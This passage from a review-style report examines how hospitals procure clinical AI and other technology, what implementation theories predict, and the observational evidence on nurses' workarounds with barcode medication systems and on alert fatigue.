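The studies also contain no example of a manager signing a contract before staff could object to changes in their jobs, though a manager planning such changes might prefer to. Staff do worry about their jobs. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of an NHS tool that prioritises chest X-rays, some of the participants' colleagues had feared for jobs at first, and some refused to use the software at all. One of the Swedish projects looked into moving or retraining staff as part of its preparations. Nair and colleagues argue that an organisation should work out early how roles will change, because otherwise it is harder to win staff support and to ensure that staff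 are treated ethically.

### The case for a narrow buying group

The best argument for letting fewer people choose comes from the English programme itself. Its ten panels received an average of 6.6 bids each, about 66 in all, at a time when radiologists and radiographers were badly needed elsewhere. These bids came from sixteen suppliers, of which only two won contracts. A single expert group could have compared the sixteen once and saved many hours for patient care. Ramsay and colleagues suggest that national procurement may be worth considering, since it could free the networks to help trusts with deployment.

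Security and the need for expertise are also reasons to leave purchasing to specialists. CommonSpirit's committee dropped its ambient scribe vendor during contract renegotiations because the vendor couldn't meet requirements on the use of patient data. A ward nurse could have used that scribe for years without learning what the company did with the recordings. An executive at the US academic centre said that its IT purchasing committee turned down more proposals than it approved, because money was limited and a mistake could waste millions of dollars. Staff who had each asked for a favourite tool might find it harder to turn down one another's requests.

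Common standards help too. One English network had already put all its trusts on the same image storage system, and its lead reported that this made the AI much easier to install.

The cases don't support leaving clinicians out to save time, however. A consultant radiologist in the English programme called the selection quick and said that the legal challenges afterwards took longest. Those challenges, the separate contracts, the differences between IT systems and the repeated approvals would all have been there even without clinicians on the panels. Finding dates for panel meetings took time, but it can hardly explain a ten-month delay. The US centre had an executive committee and still spent two years on a tool that it abandoned.

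The security argument is sound, but it justifies adding specialists who can refuse a vendor, not removing anyone. CommonSpirit's committee has broad expertise, with members from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance, although "clinical" may mean leaders who no longer work on a ward. The English networks that had panel members score only the parts matching their expertise kept clinicians on the panel without making them score the cyber-security annexes.

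Specialists can't supply knowledge of the local problem. Trusts that had recorded many safety incidents with misplaced feeding tubes, which can deliver feed into a patient's lungs, had good reason to want AI that checks tube position on an X-ray. Trusts with long queues cared more about sorting urgent scans from routine ones. A national buyer would have to collect this information from the trusts or guess. Central standards can also fail if they don't suit the people who apply them, as the radiologists' rejection of the reporting codes showed.

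A central team could therefore check security, negotiate terms and handle complaints from losing suppliers, while front-line staff decide what the tool must do and try it before anyone signs a contract. The Danish and Swedish sites in CAIDX already had part of this arrangement, with central innovation groups that handled the administrative and regulatory work of testing AI prototypes. Dividing the work this way would still take clinicians' time, but far less than reading 66 bids.

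## What implementation theory predicts

Several theories, mostly from implementation science and safety research, deal with what happens on the ward when a hospital buys a tool without involving the staff who will use it. Most predate current clinical AI and grew out of work on telehealth, health records or office software. Applying them to AI is a small extension, because an AI alert interrupts a nurse in much the same way as an older alert.

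### What buyers don't know about the work

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined from work-as-done. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* defines work-as-imagined as policies, guidelines and planned procedures, and work-as-done as what people actually do. In *Daily work variability in falls prevention of hospitalized patients*, nurses described how real shifts differed from their hospital's protocol. They were meant to keep bed rails up, but patients felt trapped and nurses sometimes gave in. Call-bell wires were too short, so nurses tied on a compress to lengthen them. They asked relatives to stay with patients, but the relatives didn't always come. A buyer who had read only the protocol would not know about these problems.

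Software suppliers may have the same blind spot. *Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim*, which draws on ten large IT projects in Quebec, reports that suppliers may build for the main clinical and administrative scenarios, which don't always match how a particular hospital works. Staff then have to adjust to the software.

Departing from a procedure can be good practice. *Guideline developers are not the only experts* gives the example of experienced primary care doctors who don't take a full set of vital signs from every patient because they can tell who is safe to send home. Making the measurements compulsory will turn up abnormal readings in some patients who were safe to send home, and lead to further investigations they didn't need.

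Researchers disagree about whether planners can close the gap. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* argues that they can't, because people will always find shortcuts and adapt procedures to local conditions. If that is right, involving nurses in choosing a tool can narrow the gap but not close it, and a few workarounds afterwards would not mean that involving them had failed.

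### Fit and use

The idea that a tool must match the work has a long history outside medicine. In *Task-Technology Fit and Individual Performance*, Goodhue and Thompson (1995) argued that a technology improves someone's performance only if the person uses it and it fits the task. By fit they meant the match between what the task requires, what the person can do and what the technology does. Data on more than 600 people in two companies gave the model moderate support. The model implies that if a hospital requires staff to use a badly matched tool, even full compliance should do little for performance.

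The FITT framework ("Fit between Individuals, Task and Technology") applies the idea of fit to clinical settings. *IT-adoption and the interaction of task, technology and individuals* sets out the framework and counts paper forms as part of the technology, which makes sense on a ward where staff use both paper and computers. Poor fit may lead to frustration and eventually a boycott, according to *Identification of Factors Influencing the Adoption of Health Information Technology by Nurses*, and a stable fit is almost impossible because organisations and technology keep changing.

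Fit also differs between departments that use the same product, so a buyer who studies only the software cannot predict it. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) followed three clinics in one UK hospital trust that offered consultations over Skype. The diabetes clinic for young adults and the cancer surgery clinic eventually held about 20% of their follow-up appointments by video. The clinic for pregnant women with diabetes gave up on video. Its patients typically saw several clinicians across departments and kept their own paper notes, so the doctor on the screen didn't have them.

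### Two long lists of obstacles

The Skype clinics belonged to one of six UK programmes that Greenhalgh and colleagues studied to develop the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). The team carried out 165 semi-structured interviews, observed for more than 400 hours and reviewed 28 earlier frameworks.

NASSS has seven domains:

- the patient's condition
- the technology
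- the value proposition, meaning whether the technology is worth having and for whom
- the adopters, who are staff, patients and family carers
- the organisation
- the wider context, such as law, regulation and funding
- adaptation over time

Within each domain, people planning a project judge whether the issues are simple, complicated or complex. Complicated issues have many parts, while complex ones are unpredictable and hard to break down. In the six programmes, complicated projects were difficult but possible. Projects with complexity in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

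The framework has no question directly about whether staff helped to choose the tool. Its nearest questions are how staff roles will change, whether new routines conflict with old ones, what work the implementation needs and who will do it. On this account, leaving out front-line users matters because buyers are then more likely to answer those questions wrongly. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that planners typically underestimated the work of implementation, much of which was hidden. They also endorsed an older principle that front-line workers should help to redesign work routines early on, and observed that health care had rarely applied it adequately.

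Staff in these programmes sometimes rejected technology because of poor fit, such as usability problems, but more often because they worried about their scope of practice, patients' safety or, in some cases, their jobs. So leaving staff out could do damage by depriving the buyer of their knowledge and by giving them no reason to commit to the tool. A hospital can fix one problem without the other. An engineer who spends a week on a ward can supply the knowledge without winning anyone over, and a staff vote between two poor products may win commitment to a tool that doesn't fit.

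The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is longer still. The current version has 48 factors, some subdivided, in five domains: the innovation, the outer setting, the inner setting, the individuals involved and the implementation process. The original 2009 version merged ideas from 19 existing theories, as *Implementation science in nutrition practice* describes. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers who had used the framework, then revised it in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*.

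Several factors are directly relevant to purchasing. "Compatibility" is how well the innovation fits existing workflows and systems. "Trialability" is whether an organisation can test it on a small scale and then undo it, which is hard if IT switches on an EHR function for every ward at once. Other factors are how far the people running the project collect information about the needs of the staff who will deliver the innovation, encourage those staff to take part, and adapt the innovation or the setting afterwards.

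### How a tool becomes routine, or changes

Normalisation Process Theory, which the sociologists May and Finch set out in 2009, describes the work people do to make a new practice routine. It divides this work into four kinds. Coherence is making sense of the practice, cognitive participation is getting people to commit to it, collective action is carrying it out, and reflexive monitoring is judging whether it is worthwhile. According to *Normalisation process theory*, these overlap and don't follow a fixed order.

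Executives who choose a tool do much of their own sense-making during the purchase. They know which problem it should solve and why they rejected the alternatives. Nurses who first see it at a training session start from nothing, often during a shift. The theory also includes a warning that a practice can become normal without being good, and the paper's example is the overprescription of antibiotics. Routinely silencing an alert could become as normal as answering it.

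Harrison, Koppel and Bar-Lev's 2007 sociotechnical account puts more weight on change after installation. In a later chapter, *Interactive Sociotechnical Analysis*, Harrison and Koppel distinguish the uses that designers and managers intend from those that emerge in practice. These emergent uses change how staff work together, which can lead to changes in the technology itself.

*Guide to Reducing Unintended Consequences of Electronic Health Records* (Jones, Koppel and colleagues, 2011) applies this account to the EHR and traces problems to five interactions. A new system changes working relationships, and it has to work with existing buildings and equipment. Policies and hierarchies shape how staff use it, as do the other systems around it. Finally, staff's reactions may force a redesign.

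In one of their cases, a hospital bought computers on wheels to save the cost of a computer in every room. In rooms with two beds, the carts couldn't reach the far bed unless somebody moved the furniture, so nurses had to walk back and forth to type in each answer or memorise everything the patient told them. The hospital then made the carts slimmer by removing the drawers, which held supplies and a bin for used needles. The nurses said that nobody had consulted them about that either. Adapting a tool after purchase can therefore repeat the mistake of not consulting the staff who use it.

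### An invented example: the fall alert

Together, the theories suggest a causal chain from exclusion to harm. The following hospital and all its numbers are invented.

Executives watch a vendor demonstrate software that detects when a patient at high risk of falling is trying to get out of bed. An actor sits up, a phone buzzes and a nurse standing nearby walks over. The hospital buys the system for all its wards before any ward nurse has seen it, and sends the alerts to nurses' phones.

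The chain begins with the executives not knowing that nurses on Ward 6 leave their phones outside isolation rooms, that one nurse looks after 14 patients at night, or that many patients sit on the edge of the bed to eat. They could have learned this without involving nurses in the purchase, for instance from a manager who still works shifts. The chain depends on the buyer not knowing these things, and excluding nurses is only the most likely reason for that.

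The result is poor fit. Ward 6 gets 40 alerts per shift and 4 are correct, which is a positive predictive value of 10%. The other 36 come from patients who are eating, reaching for a glass or standing up with a physiotherapist beside them.

Poor fit creates extra work. If a nurse needs three minutes to check and clear each of 36 false alerts in a shift, the ward loses 108 minutes. Managers may not notice this work. *Caring for Computers*, a study of nurses in a Taiwanese teaching hospital during the introduction of new information systems, describes troubleshooting and coordination that are easily seen as a natural part of the day rather than as work.

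Staff may then find a workaround, such as leaving all the phones at the nurses' station with one colleague who clears the alerts. They may keep their phones but answer more slowly, or not at all. Or they may accept what the system shows without thinking. For example, a nurse may notice that a newly admitted man is unsteady, but the system sends no alert because it doesn't have his details yet. She is busy, so she takes the lack of an alert to mean he is safe and moves on.

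None of these necessarily causes harm. The colleague at the station may have a good view of the beds and call out when someone really is getting up. Ignoring the 36 false alerts does no harm in itself. The danger is a slow response to the other 4, and even then the patient may not fall.

Unthinking acceptance is also the weakest part of the chain, because it can occur even when a tool fits the work well. Extra work may leave a nurse less time for her own checks, but nurses probably trust a tool that is convenient and usually right more than one that keeps buzzing for no reason. Nurses who help to choose a pleasant, accurate alert could end up relying on it more. *What are the unintended patient safety consequences of healthcare technologies?*, an interview study with patients, carers and professionals, identified extra burden on users and over-reliance as two of five safety themes, but that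 doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Predictions that could fail

The chain is only useful as a theory if some result would count against it. It yields four predictions.

| Prediction | Result at the invented hospital that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Workarounds cluster where fit is poor | Nurses pool their phones just as often on wards where the alert suits the work as on Ward 6 |
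| Response falls as useless alerts rise | Nurses answer correct alerts as quickly after forty false ones as after four |
| Early involvement improves fit | The alert causes as much extra work at hospitals where nurses tested it before purchase as at hospitals where they didn't |
| Later adaptation repairs some of the damage | The hospital cuts the false alerts, but workarounds and slow responses continue as before |

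To test these predictions fairly, researchers would have to rate each ward's fit before they looked for workarounds. If they treated a workaround as proof of poor fit, the prediction could never be proved wrong.

A test of the prediction about response should measure how quickly nurses answer correct alerts, because total responses could fall if nurses have learned to recognise false ones, which would be an improvement. Busy shifts also produce more alerts and slower answers, so a fair comparison needs shifts with similar staffing.

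In a test of early involvement, nurses who had no part in choosing the product should rate its fit, because members of the selection panel may defend their choice. The test should also compare hospitals with similar budgets and IT support.

The prediction about later adaptation matters most for judging how important the purchase itself is. If the hospital can remove most false alerts by spending an afternoon raising the score at which the software sends an alert, leaving nurses out has done little harm. But a higher threshold will probably miss some patients who are getting up. And if nurses can't carry phones into isolation rooms, changing the threshold won't help. The hospital would need another way to deliver the alert, and the contract may not provide one. The theories don't specify how much damage adaptation should repair, so a researcher would have to set a figure in advance.

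### Whether the frameworks can forecast

Researchers mostly use the frameworks to explain what has already happened. *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research* (Kirk, Kelley and colleagues, 2016) found 26 studies that made meaningful use of CFIR, 15 of which applied it after implementation. This is a reasonable way to learn from a failure, but a weak test of the framework. With 48 factors to choose from, a researcher can nearly always find several that went badly in a failed project, and probably a few that went badly in a successful one.

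The *Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* says the aim is to "predict or explain" barriers and facilitators to implementation success, but predicting and explaining are quite different. Damschroder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how the factors relate to one another and to outcomes. Without that, a hospital can list twenty concerns about a fall alert but can't tell which would make it fail. In their survey, 58% of the researchers found CFIR at least partly more complicated than necessary, and only 16% thought it easy for non-researchers to use.

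NASSS has a similar problem. *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* used the framework's seven domains to organise its interview questions and results. This gives an orderly account of what people said, but not a testable prediction.

Greenhalgh and colleagues don't claim to make firm predictions, because they don't think anyone can say in advance which elements will prove critical in a given case. Still, their finding that projects with complexity in several domains rarely become routine could serve as a forecast. They drew it from the six programmes they used to build the framework, so those programmes can't test it independently. Colleagues working on ten other programmes found a near-final version of the framework helpful, some while planning and some while looking back on failures. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe this as a brief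 test of face validity, meaning that the framework seemed sensible to people who knew the field.

*A Patient-Driven Mobile Health Innovation in Cystic Fibrosis Care* comes closer to a real test. It compared nine clinics, using NASSS and a tool for rating complexity to explain why adoption among patients differed. Comparing sites is more demanding than studying a single case, but the study set out to explain the differences, not forecast them. In a stronger design, researchers would score each hospital before launch, put the scores away and check a year later whether the low-scoring projects had failed.

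Researchers have turned the four kinds of work in Normalisation Process Theory into a questionnaire, NoMAD, and *Validation of the German Normalisation Process Theory Measure G-NoMAD* reports that the four hold up as distinct mechanisms across settings and users. That makes them easier to measure consistently, but doesn't show that a low score predicts that implementation will fail. Goodhue and Thompson tested their model quantitatively and found moderate support, but they studied individual performance at two companies, not patient safety.

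Even a framework that forecast well might reveal little about the effect of user involvement, which is one factor among dozens. One comparison in Greenhalgh and colleagues' study appears to favour involving users, but it can't separate the effect of the design process from the effects of advertising and support. A small software company developed a web portal in-house to help families organise a relative's care, and fewer than five families ever actively used it. A carers' charity designed an app for the same purpose with its users, and more than 1,000 families took it up. But the charity also advertised the app by mass mailing, invited people to use it and ran a helpdesk, while the company had at first assumed that nobody would need training or support.

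NASSS and CFIR mainly explain whether a technology is adopted and stays in use, which is not what matters most to patients. A fall alert that every nurse used for ten years would count as a success on that measure, even if it never prevented a fall. To find evidence of harm, researchers have to look at how staff use a tool and what then happens to their patients.

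## Observed workarounds in hospital technology

Some of the best observational evidence on workarounds comes from barcode checks on medicines, which hospitals used long before today's AI. A nurse scans the drug's packet and the patient's wristband, and the software gives an alert if the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match the prescription. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and record a reason. Giving the drug is the last step, so colleagues have little chance to catch an error there.

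### Barcodes on doorjambs and belts

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied barcode medication checks at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses on medicine rounds, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer records from four of the hospitals, covering about 308,000 doses. They checked practices against hospital policy before classing them as workarounds, and identified 15 types.

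In the best-known workaround, nurses made spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to computer carts, scanners and doorjambs, or wore them on belt rings or as bangles on a sleeve. A nurse could then scan a copy in the corridor, and the software would record that the patient had been correctly identified even though the patient wasn't there.

Other workarounds were simpler. Some nurses carried several patients' scanned medicines on one cart. When a dose needed several tablets, some scanned one packet repeatedly, although another packet might have held a different strength. Others muted the alarm because it might disturb patients, or recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. Many doctors had no training or log-in for the system, so they didn't use it to check which drugs a patient had actually received.

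Koppel and colleagues traced these practices to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed their wristbands or soaked them. Some carts were too big for the room or had to stay plugged in to a socket in the hall, so a nurse at the bedside couldn't see the warning on the cart's screen. Batteries failed, so staff began charging them continually, which made them fail sooner. On some packets, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

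Causes and workarounds rarely matched one to one. Any of 19 causes, including a torn label, an emergency and a lack of training, could lead a nurse to give a drug without scanning it. Retraining everybody would therefore address only some of these causes. Koppel and colleagues thought that repeating the rules might not help much and that, with rare exceptions, following a procedure should be easier than working around it.

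The computer records show that staff entered 10.3% of doses without a confirming scan of the drug. In 24,620 of these 31,772 overrides, they recorded only that the barcode wouldn't scan, so it is unclear whether the label or the scanner was at fault. Koppel and colleagues warned that the records contain staff's explanations for overrides and don't measure how common each workaround was. The records also would not reveal the use of the barcode on the doorjamb, because the software registers a scan of a copied barcode as a valid check. This is a good reason to send observers to a ward even when the hospital has complete electronic records.

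Even with these workarounds, scanner alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient 23,828 times in one year at the four hospitals, or nearly four times for every thousand scans. A hospital that abandoned its scanners because nurses worked around them would lose those corrections.

The study didn't measure errors or harm, so the consequences it lists, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient, are only possible ones. It also can't properly test whether workarounds cluster where fit is poor, because the researchers didn't rate each ward's fit separately.

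### Workarounds and medication errors

The main question of a study in four Dutch hospitals was whether workarounds are associated with actual errors. The researchers had stated this question in a published protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), so the answer is unlikely to be a chance finding among many comparisons. Three pharmacy students who had passed an examination in observation followed nurses on their medicine rounds. In this "disguised" observation, nurses knew that someone was watching them but not exactly what the observer was recording.

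*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The students recorded 5,793 medication administrations to 1,230 patients, and 66% involved at least one workaround. (A later analysis of the same data counted 3,633 administrations with workarounds, or 62.7%.) Administrations with a workaround had higher odds of a medication error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06).

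Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. Suppose that 10 of every 100 medicine administrations involve an error when nurses follow the procedure (an invented figure), so the odds of an error are 10 to 90. An odds ratio of 3.06 raises them to about 31 to 90, or roughly 25 errors in every 100. Errors therefore become about two and a half times as common, although the odds triple. If errors are very rare to begin with, the two increases are nearly the same. "Adjusted" means that the researchers used statistics to allow for other differences between the administrations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.49 to 3.78, so the data fit poorly with there being no link between workarounds and errors.

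It is harder to tell whether the workarounds caused the errors. Most errors (78%) were omissions, meaning the patient didn't get the drug. Skipping a scan doesn't obviously cause an omission, since a nurse can give a tablet without scanning it. One of the American workarounds, recording a dose early, could cause one, because the nurse may never learn that the patient didn't take the drug. But rushed nurses may both skip scans and miss doses, in which case making them scan everything wouldn't reduce the missed doses and might add to them. Statistical adjustment can only account for conditions that the observers recorded.

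Errors also do not always harm patients. Van der Veen's doctoral thesis, *Information technology and medication safety* (2018), cites British research in which between 0.6% and 21% of the administration errors that reached patients harmed them. That range is too wide to estimate from the Dutch result how many patients were injured. The thesis also describes a review in which errors fell significantly in three studies and rose significantly in one after barcode checks were introduced. It attributes the rise to weak training, workarounds and other human and system factors.

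The types of workaround in the Dutch hospitals also bear on who was responsible. Departures from procedure, such as not scanning at all, made up 36%. Another 28% were problems with scanning the patient, typically because the patient had no barcode wristband. A nurse can't scan a missing wristband, even with a better scanner, so somebody has to make sure that patients get wristbands and keep them on.

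### Too few nurses, or the wrong tool

Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, re-examined the same 5,793 administrations, by 272 nurses, to find when workarounds happened. The strongest factor was the number of patients per registered nurse on the ward. With six or more patients per nurse, 85% of administrations involved a workaround, compared with 45% with five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61).

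Workarounds were also more common in the evening. Between 6 and 10 p.m., 94% of administrations involved one, compared with 54% in the morning. Adjustment reduced the odds ratio from 8.79 to 3.60, which suggests that other differences between evenings and mornings explained part of the gap. The odds of a workaround were somewhat higher for drugs that patients don't swallow, such as injections and inhaled medicines, than for tablets (odds ratio 1.28), and were also higher for drugs from rarely used classes (1.49). An injection may need mixing first, and the bag the nurse hangs may have no barcode even if the vial had one.

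Nurses with more than two years' experience worked around the system about as often as newer colleagues. The share of drugs that came with a barcode made no clear difference either, although missing barcodes had been one cause of workarounds in the American hospitals.

The obvious explanation is that busy nurses skip steps to save time. If so, understaffing can lead to workarounds even when the tool is well chosen. Ward nurses could have picked the best scanner on the market and still been too busy to use it properly on the evening round. The American list also included insufficient staffing, but that finding came from interviews and a risk analysis, not direct observation.

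The size of the effect is uncertain. The four hospitals averaged 5, 4, 7 and 6 patients per nurse, and each used software from a different vendor. Much of the data from thinly staffed shifts therefore probably came from two hospitals and their two products. If one of those products was awkward to use, the workarounds it caused could be mistaken for an effect of having too few nurses. The analysis allowed for differences between wards and between individual nurses, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The observers also judged each action against local procedures, so they could record more workarounds at a hospital with stricter rules even if nurses there behaved the same way.

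The results by day of the week deserve less weight. Monday, Wednesday and Saturday had higher odds of a workaround than Sunday, but Tuesday, Thursday and Friday showed no clear difference from Sunday. This pattern only partly fits van der Veen and colleagues' suggestion that nurses work around the system more on busy weekdays. With this many factors in one analysis, a few will probably stand out by chance.

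Staffing and fit overlap as explanations, because fit includes whether staff have time to use a tool. A check that takes an extra 40 seconds per drug might suit a ward with four patients per nurse and be unworkable on one with seven. Nurses on the purchasing panel could tell the buyer that, but a different scanner wouldn't add a nurse to the evening shift. Van der Veen and colleagues suggested that pharmacy technicians might give the medicines instead of nurses, but acknowledged that this could be costly and that technicians would know less about the patients.

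### When the workaround protects the patient

Some nurses would defend many of the workarounds described so far, even though they look like lapses. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) reports fieldwork on six wards of two Australian hospitals that used electronic medication records. The ethics approval numbers suggest that the fieldwork took place years before publication. A researcher observed all or part of 91 shifts, including nights, and the team held 46 interviews and seven focus groups.

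Infection control is the clearest example. Nurses were meant to wheel the computer to the bedside to check the patient and the drug against the record, but many left it at the door when patients were in isolation. One nurse explained that she had to weigh the danger of spreading resistant bacteria against that of a medication mistake. To reduce the risk of mistakes, nurses then used further workarounds, such as labelling medicine cups, or printing the record and throwing the paper away inside the room. Sometimes a colleague stood in the doorway and read out the details.

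Nurses were in a similar position when a prescription had expired and no doctor was available to renew it. They could withhold the drug, which they thought might harm the patient, or give it without a valid order, which they thought might harm their careers. They described good nursing as safe, efficient, centred on the patient and helpful to colleagues, and some saw a sensible workaround as proof of expertise. One felt respected when a colleague trusted her enough not to witness her giving a drug.

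Many nurses were uneasy about their workarounds, which they called "naughty" or "dodgy". They feared that managers who ignored a workaround on an ordinary day would blame the nurse after an accident. One nurse said in an interview that she never used workarounds, but the researcher had seen her use them, and in a group discussion she agreed that they were a normal part of the job. Surveys and interviews may therefore understate how common workarounds are.

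The two hospitals also show how a small feature of the software can change what staff do. In one, an alert for overdue medicines appeared next to the patient's name on the ward list, and colleagues could easily see which nurse was responsible. Nurses there felt stressed and worried about looking lazy or unable to cope. In the other, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and nurses mostly took it as a reminder. The researchers also recorded workarounds, such as marking a late medicine as "delayed", which removed the alert even though the patient had not received the drug. The display doesn't fully explain why the nurses felt differently, because those in the second hospital shared their patients as a team.

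In *Evaluating the medication process in the context of CPOE use*, Niazkhani, Pirnejad and colleagues (2011) found that some workarounds in computerised prescribing kept work moving or protected patients, while others took up staff time or put patients in danger. *Factors contributing to healthcare professionals’ adaptive capacity with hospital standardization*, a review of how staff adapt to standard procedures, describes nurses who skipped the protocol for counting surgical instruments in life-threatening emergencies.

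The benefits of workarounds are much less well measured than the risks. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found none that had measured a gain in patient safety from a workaround. One study found that nurses who didn't check a patient's identity were significantly more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug. The difference may be partly due to what researchers count. The Dutch observers recorded workarounds and errors in giving medicines, so if a nurse kept a contaminated scanner out of a room, their data would include the workaround but not any infection she prevented.

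A workaround that helps today's patient can cause trouble later because it hides the fault from people who could fix it. The 2013 review found that senior nurses pass workarounds on to junior ones, and that nurses are more likely to tackle the underlying problem when they feel safe to raise it. In the Australian hospitals, some nurses gave drugs early and signed for them at the scheduled time, so the records falsely showed that the drugs were given on schedule. Debono and colleagues (2025) propose sorting policies into three groups: those that staff may work around when it benefits the patient, those that need a senior colleague's guidance, and those that staff must always follow.

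### What carries over to AI

AI alerts on a cart or phone should face almost the same physical obstacles as barcode scanners, including isolation rooms, flat batteries and poor wireless signal. Thin staffing should matter too, particularly if a nurse has to enter data or confirm something before moving on. A public display of unanswered AI alerts could push staff to clear them quickly, as the display of overdue medicines seems to have done.

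The share of medication administrations with barcode workarounds can't be used to estimate how often staff will work around clinical AI. Barcode checks have a fixed procedure, so an observer can tell whether a nurse followed it. Much clinical AI only gives advice, and a nurse who reads a risk score and decides not to act on it may be using the tool as intended. A predictive model also estimates something uncertain, so it will sometimes be wrong even when everything works, whereas a barcode scanner compares two labels with a prescription. Ignoring the model will therefore be the right decision more often than skipping a scan.

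For the same reason, over-reliance may be more dangerous with an AI model that regularly misses cases than with a scanner. Some of the American nurses scanned a drug without reading its label because they expected the alarm to catch any mistake. Koppel and colleagues counted this as a workaround and named a false sense of security as one of the causes.

Inaccurate records could also affect AI directly. A model that reads dose times from the EHR will take in the scheduled times that nurses entered, not the times when patients got the drugs. The effect would depend on the model, and none of the barcode studies examined it. Workarounds involving AI tools need separate field studies.

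None of these studies compared tools that front-line users had helped choose with tools they hadn't. The 2025 paper opens by stating that technology designed without input from the people who deliver care leads to workarounds, but its fieldwork compared wards and nurses' feelings, not ways of buying technology. The 2013 review lists nurses' lack of involvement in decisions among the causes of workarounds, as part of a poor working climate that also includes weak leadership and little support. When these occur together, nobody can tell how many workarounds the lack of involvement causes.

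In *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries, eight of which reported workarounds in response to obstacles. The things that helped with barcode systems included involving end users, having enough staff, pilot tests and round-the-clock technical support. The obstacles included heavy workloads and a lack of extra nurses. These findings come from staff accounts and researchers' observations, with no comparison group. They make it reasonable to expect that involving nurses would prevent some workarounds, but studies in this literature have estimated the size of the link with workarounds only for staffing, time of day and type of drug.

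## Alert records and alert fatigue

Hospital software usually logs each alert, the person who received it and what that person clicked. Researchers can use these logs to study more than a million alerts, far more than an observer on a medicine round could see. But the logs don't include the reason for a click unless the software prompts the user for one, and they rarely show what happened to the patient afterwards.

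Much of this research concerns warnings that two drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the overall override rate at 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across individual studies. A high override rate is consistent with alert fatigue but is weak evidence of danger, because estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined clinical outcomes.

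The reasons staff give for overriding alerts can change how an override rate should be interpreted. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to one high reading. Some commented that the decision belonged to another doctor, so those alerts had probably reached the wrong person.

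Clinicians also override selectively. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had already had such a drug, but 4% when the patient had not. They overrode fewer warnings for patients at greater genetic risk (30%) than for those at lower risk (39%). People who dismiss every warning unread wouldn't produce that pattern. The override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so the warnings didn't steadily lose their effect.

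Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a usable definition of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews and found one, based on the number of alerts. They recommend measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is a better measure than the override rate, but somebody has to judge which responses were appropriate, and very few of the reviews reported such judgments.

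### More alerts and repeated alerts

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. These went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary care centres in and around New York. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four.

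About a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and each five-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, although Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance of those could hardly fall further.

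These findings fit the prediction that clinicians respond less as useless alerts increase, but they don't properly test it. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and couldn't check whether each alert was right. A doctor may dismiss a reminder for reasons other than fatigue, for example because the patient has already refused the vaccine three times.

Evidence from hospital wards is more worrying. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors and classed the effects as mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have indicated real deterioration, and sometimes switched them off.

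### Responses to AI-driven alerts

The Epic Deterioration Index is a machine-learning score for patients who may be getting worse. A 30-bed unit at a US academic medical centre displayed it as coloured icons in the EHR instead of pop-ups, to avoid alert fatigue. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) reports that charge nurses documented acknowledging only 18.6% of the alerts. Most nurses would have preferred alerts that interrupted them and a more prominent display.

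The response times suggest a different problem, that the alerts often came too late. Staff had typically acted hours before the patient's score crossed the alert threshold: 469 minutes before in the period without icons and 359 minutes before in the period with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A pop-up might have raised the 18.6%, but it would often have interrupted a nurse after staff had already acted.

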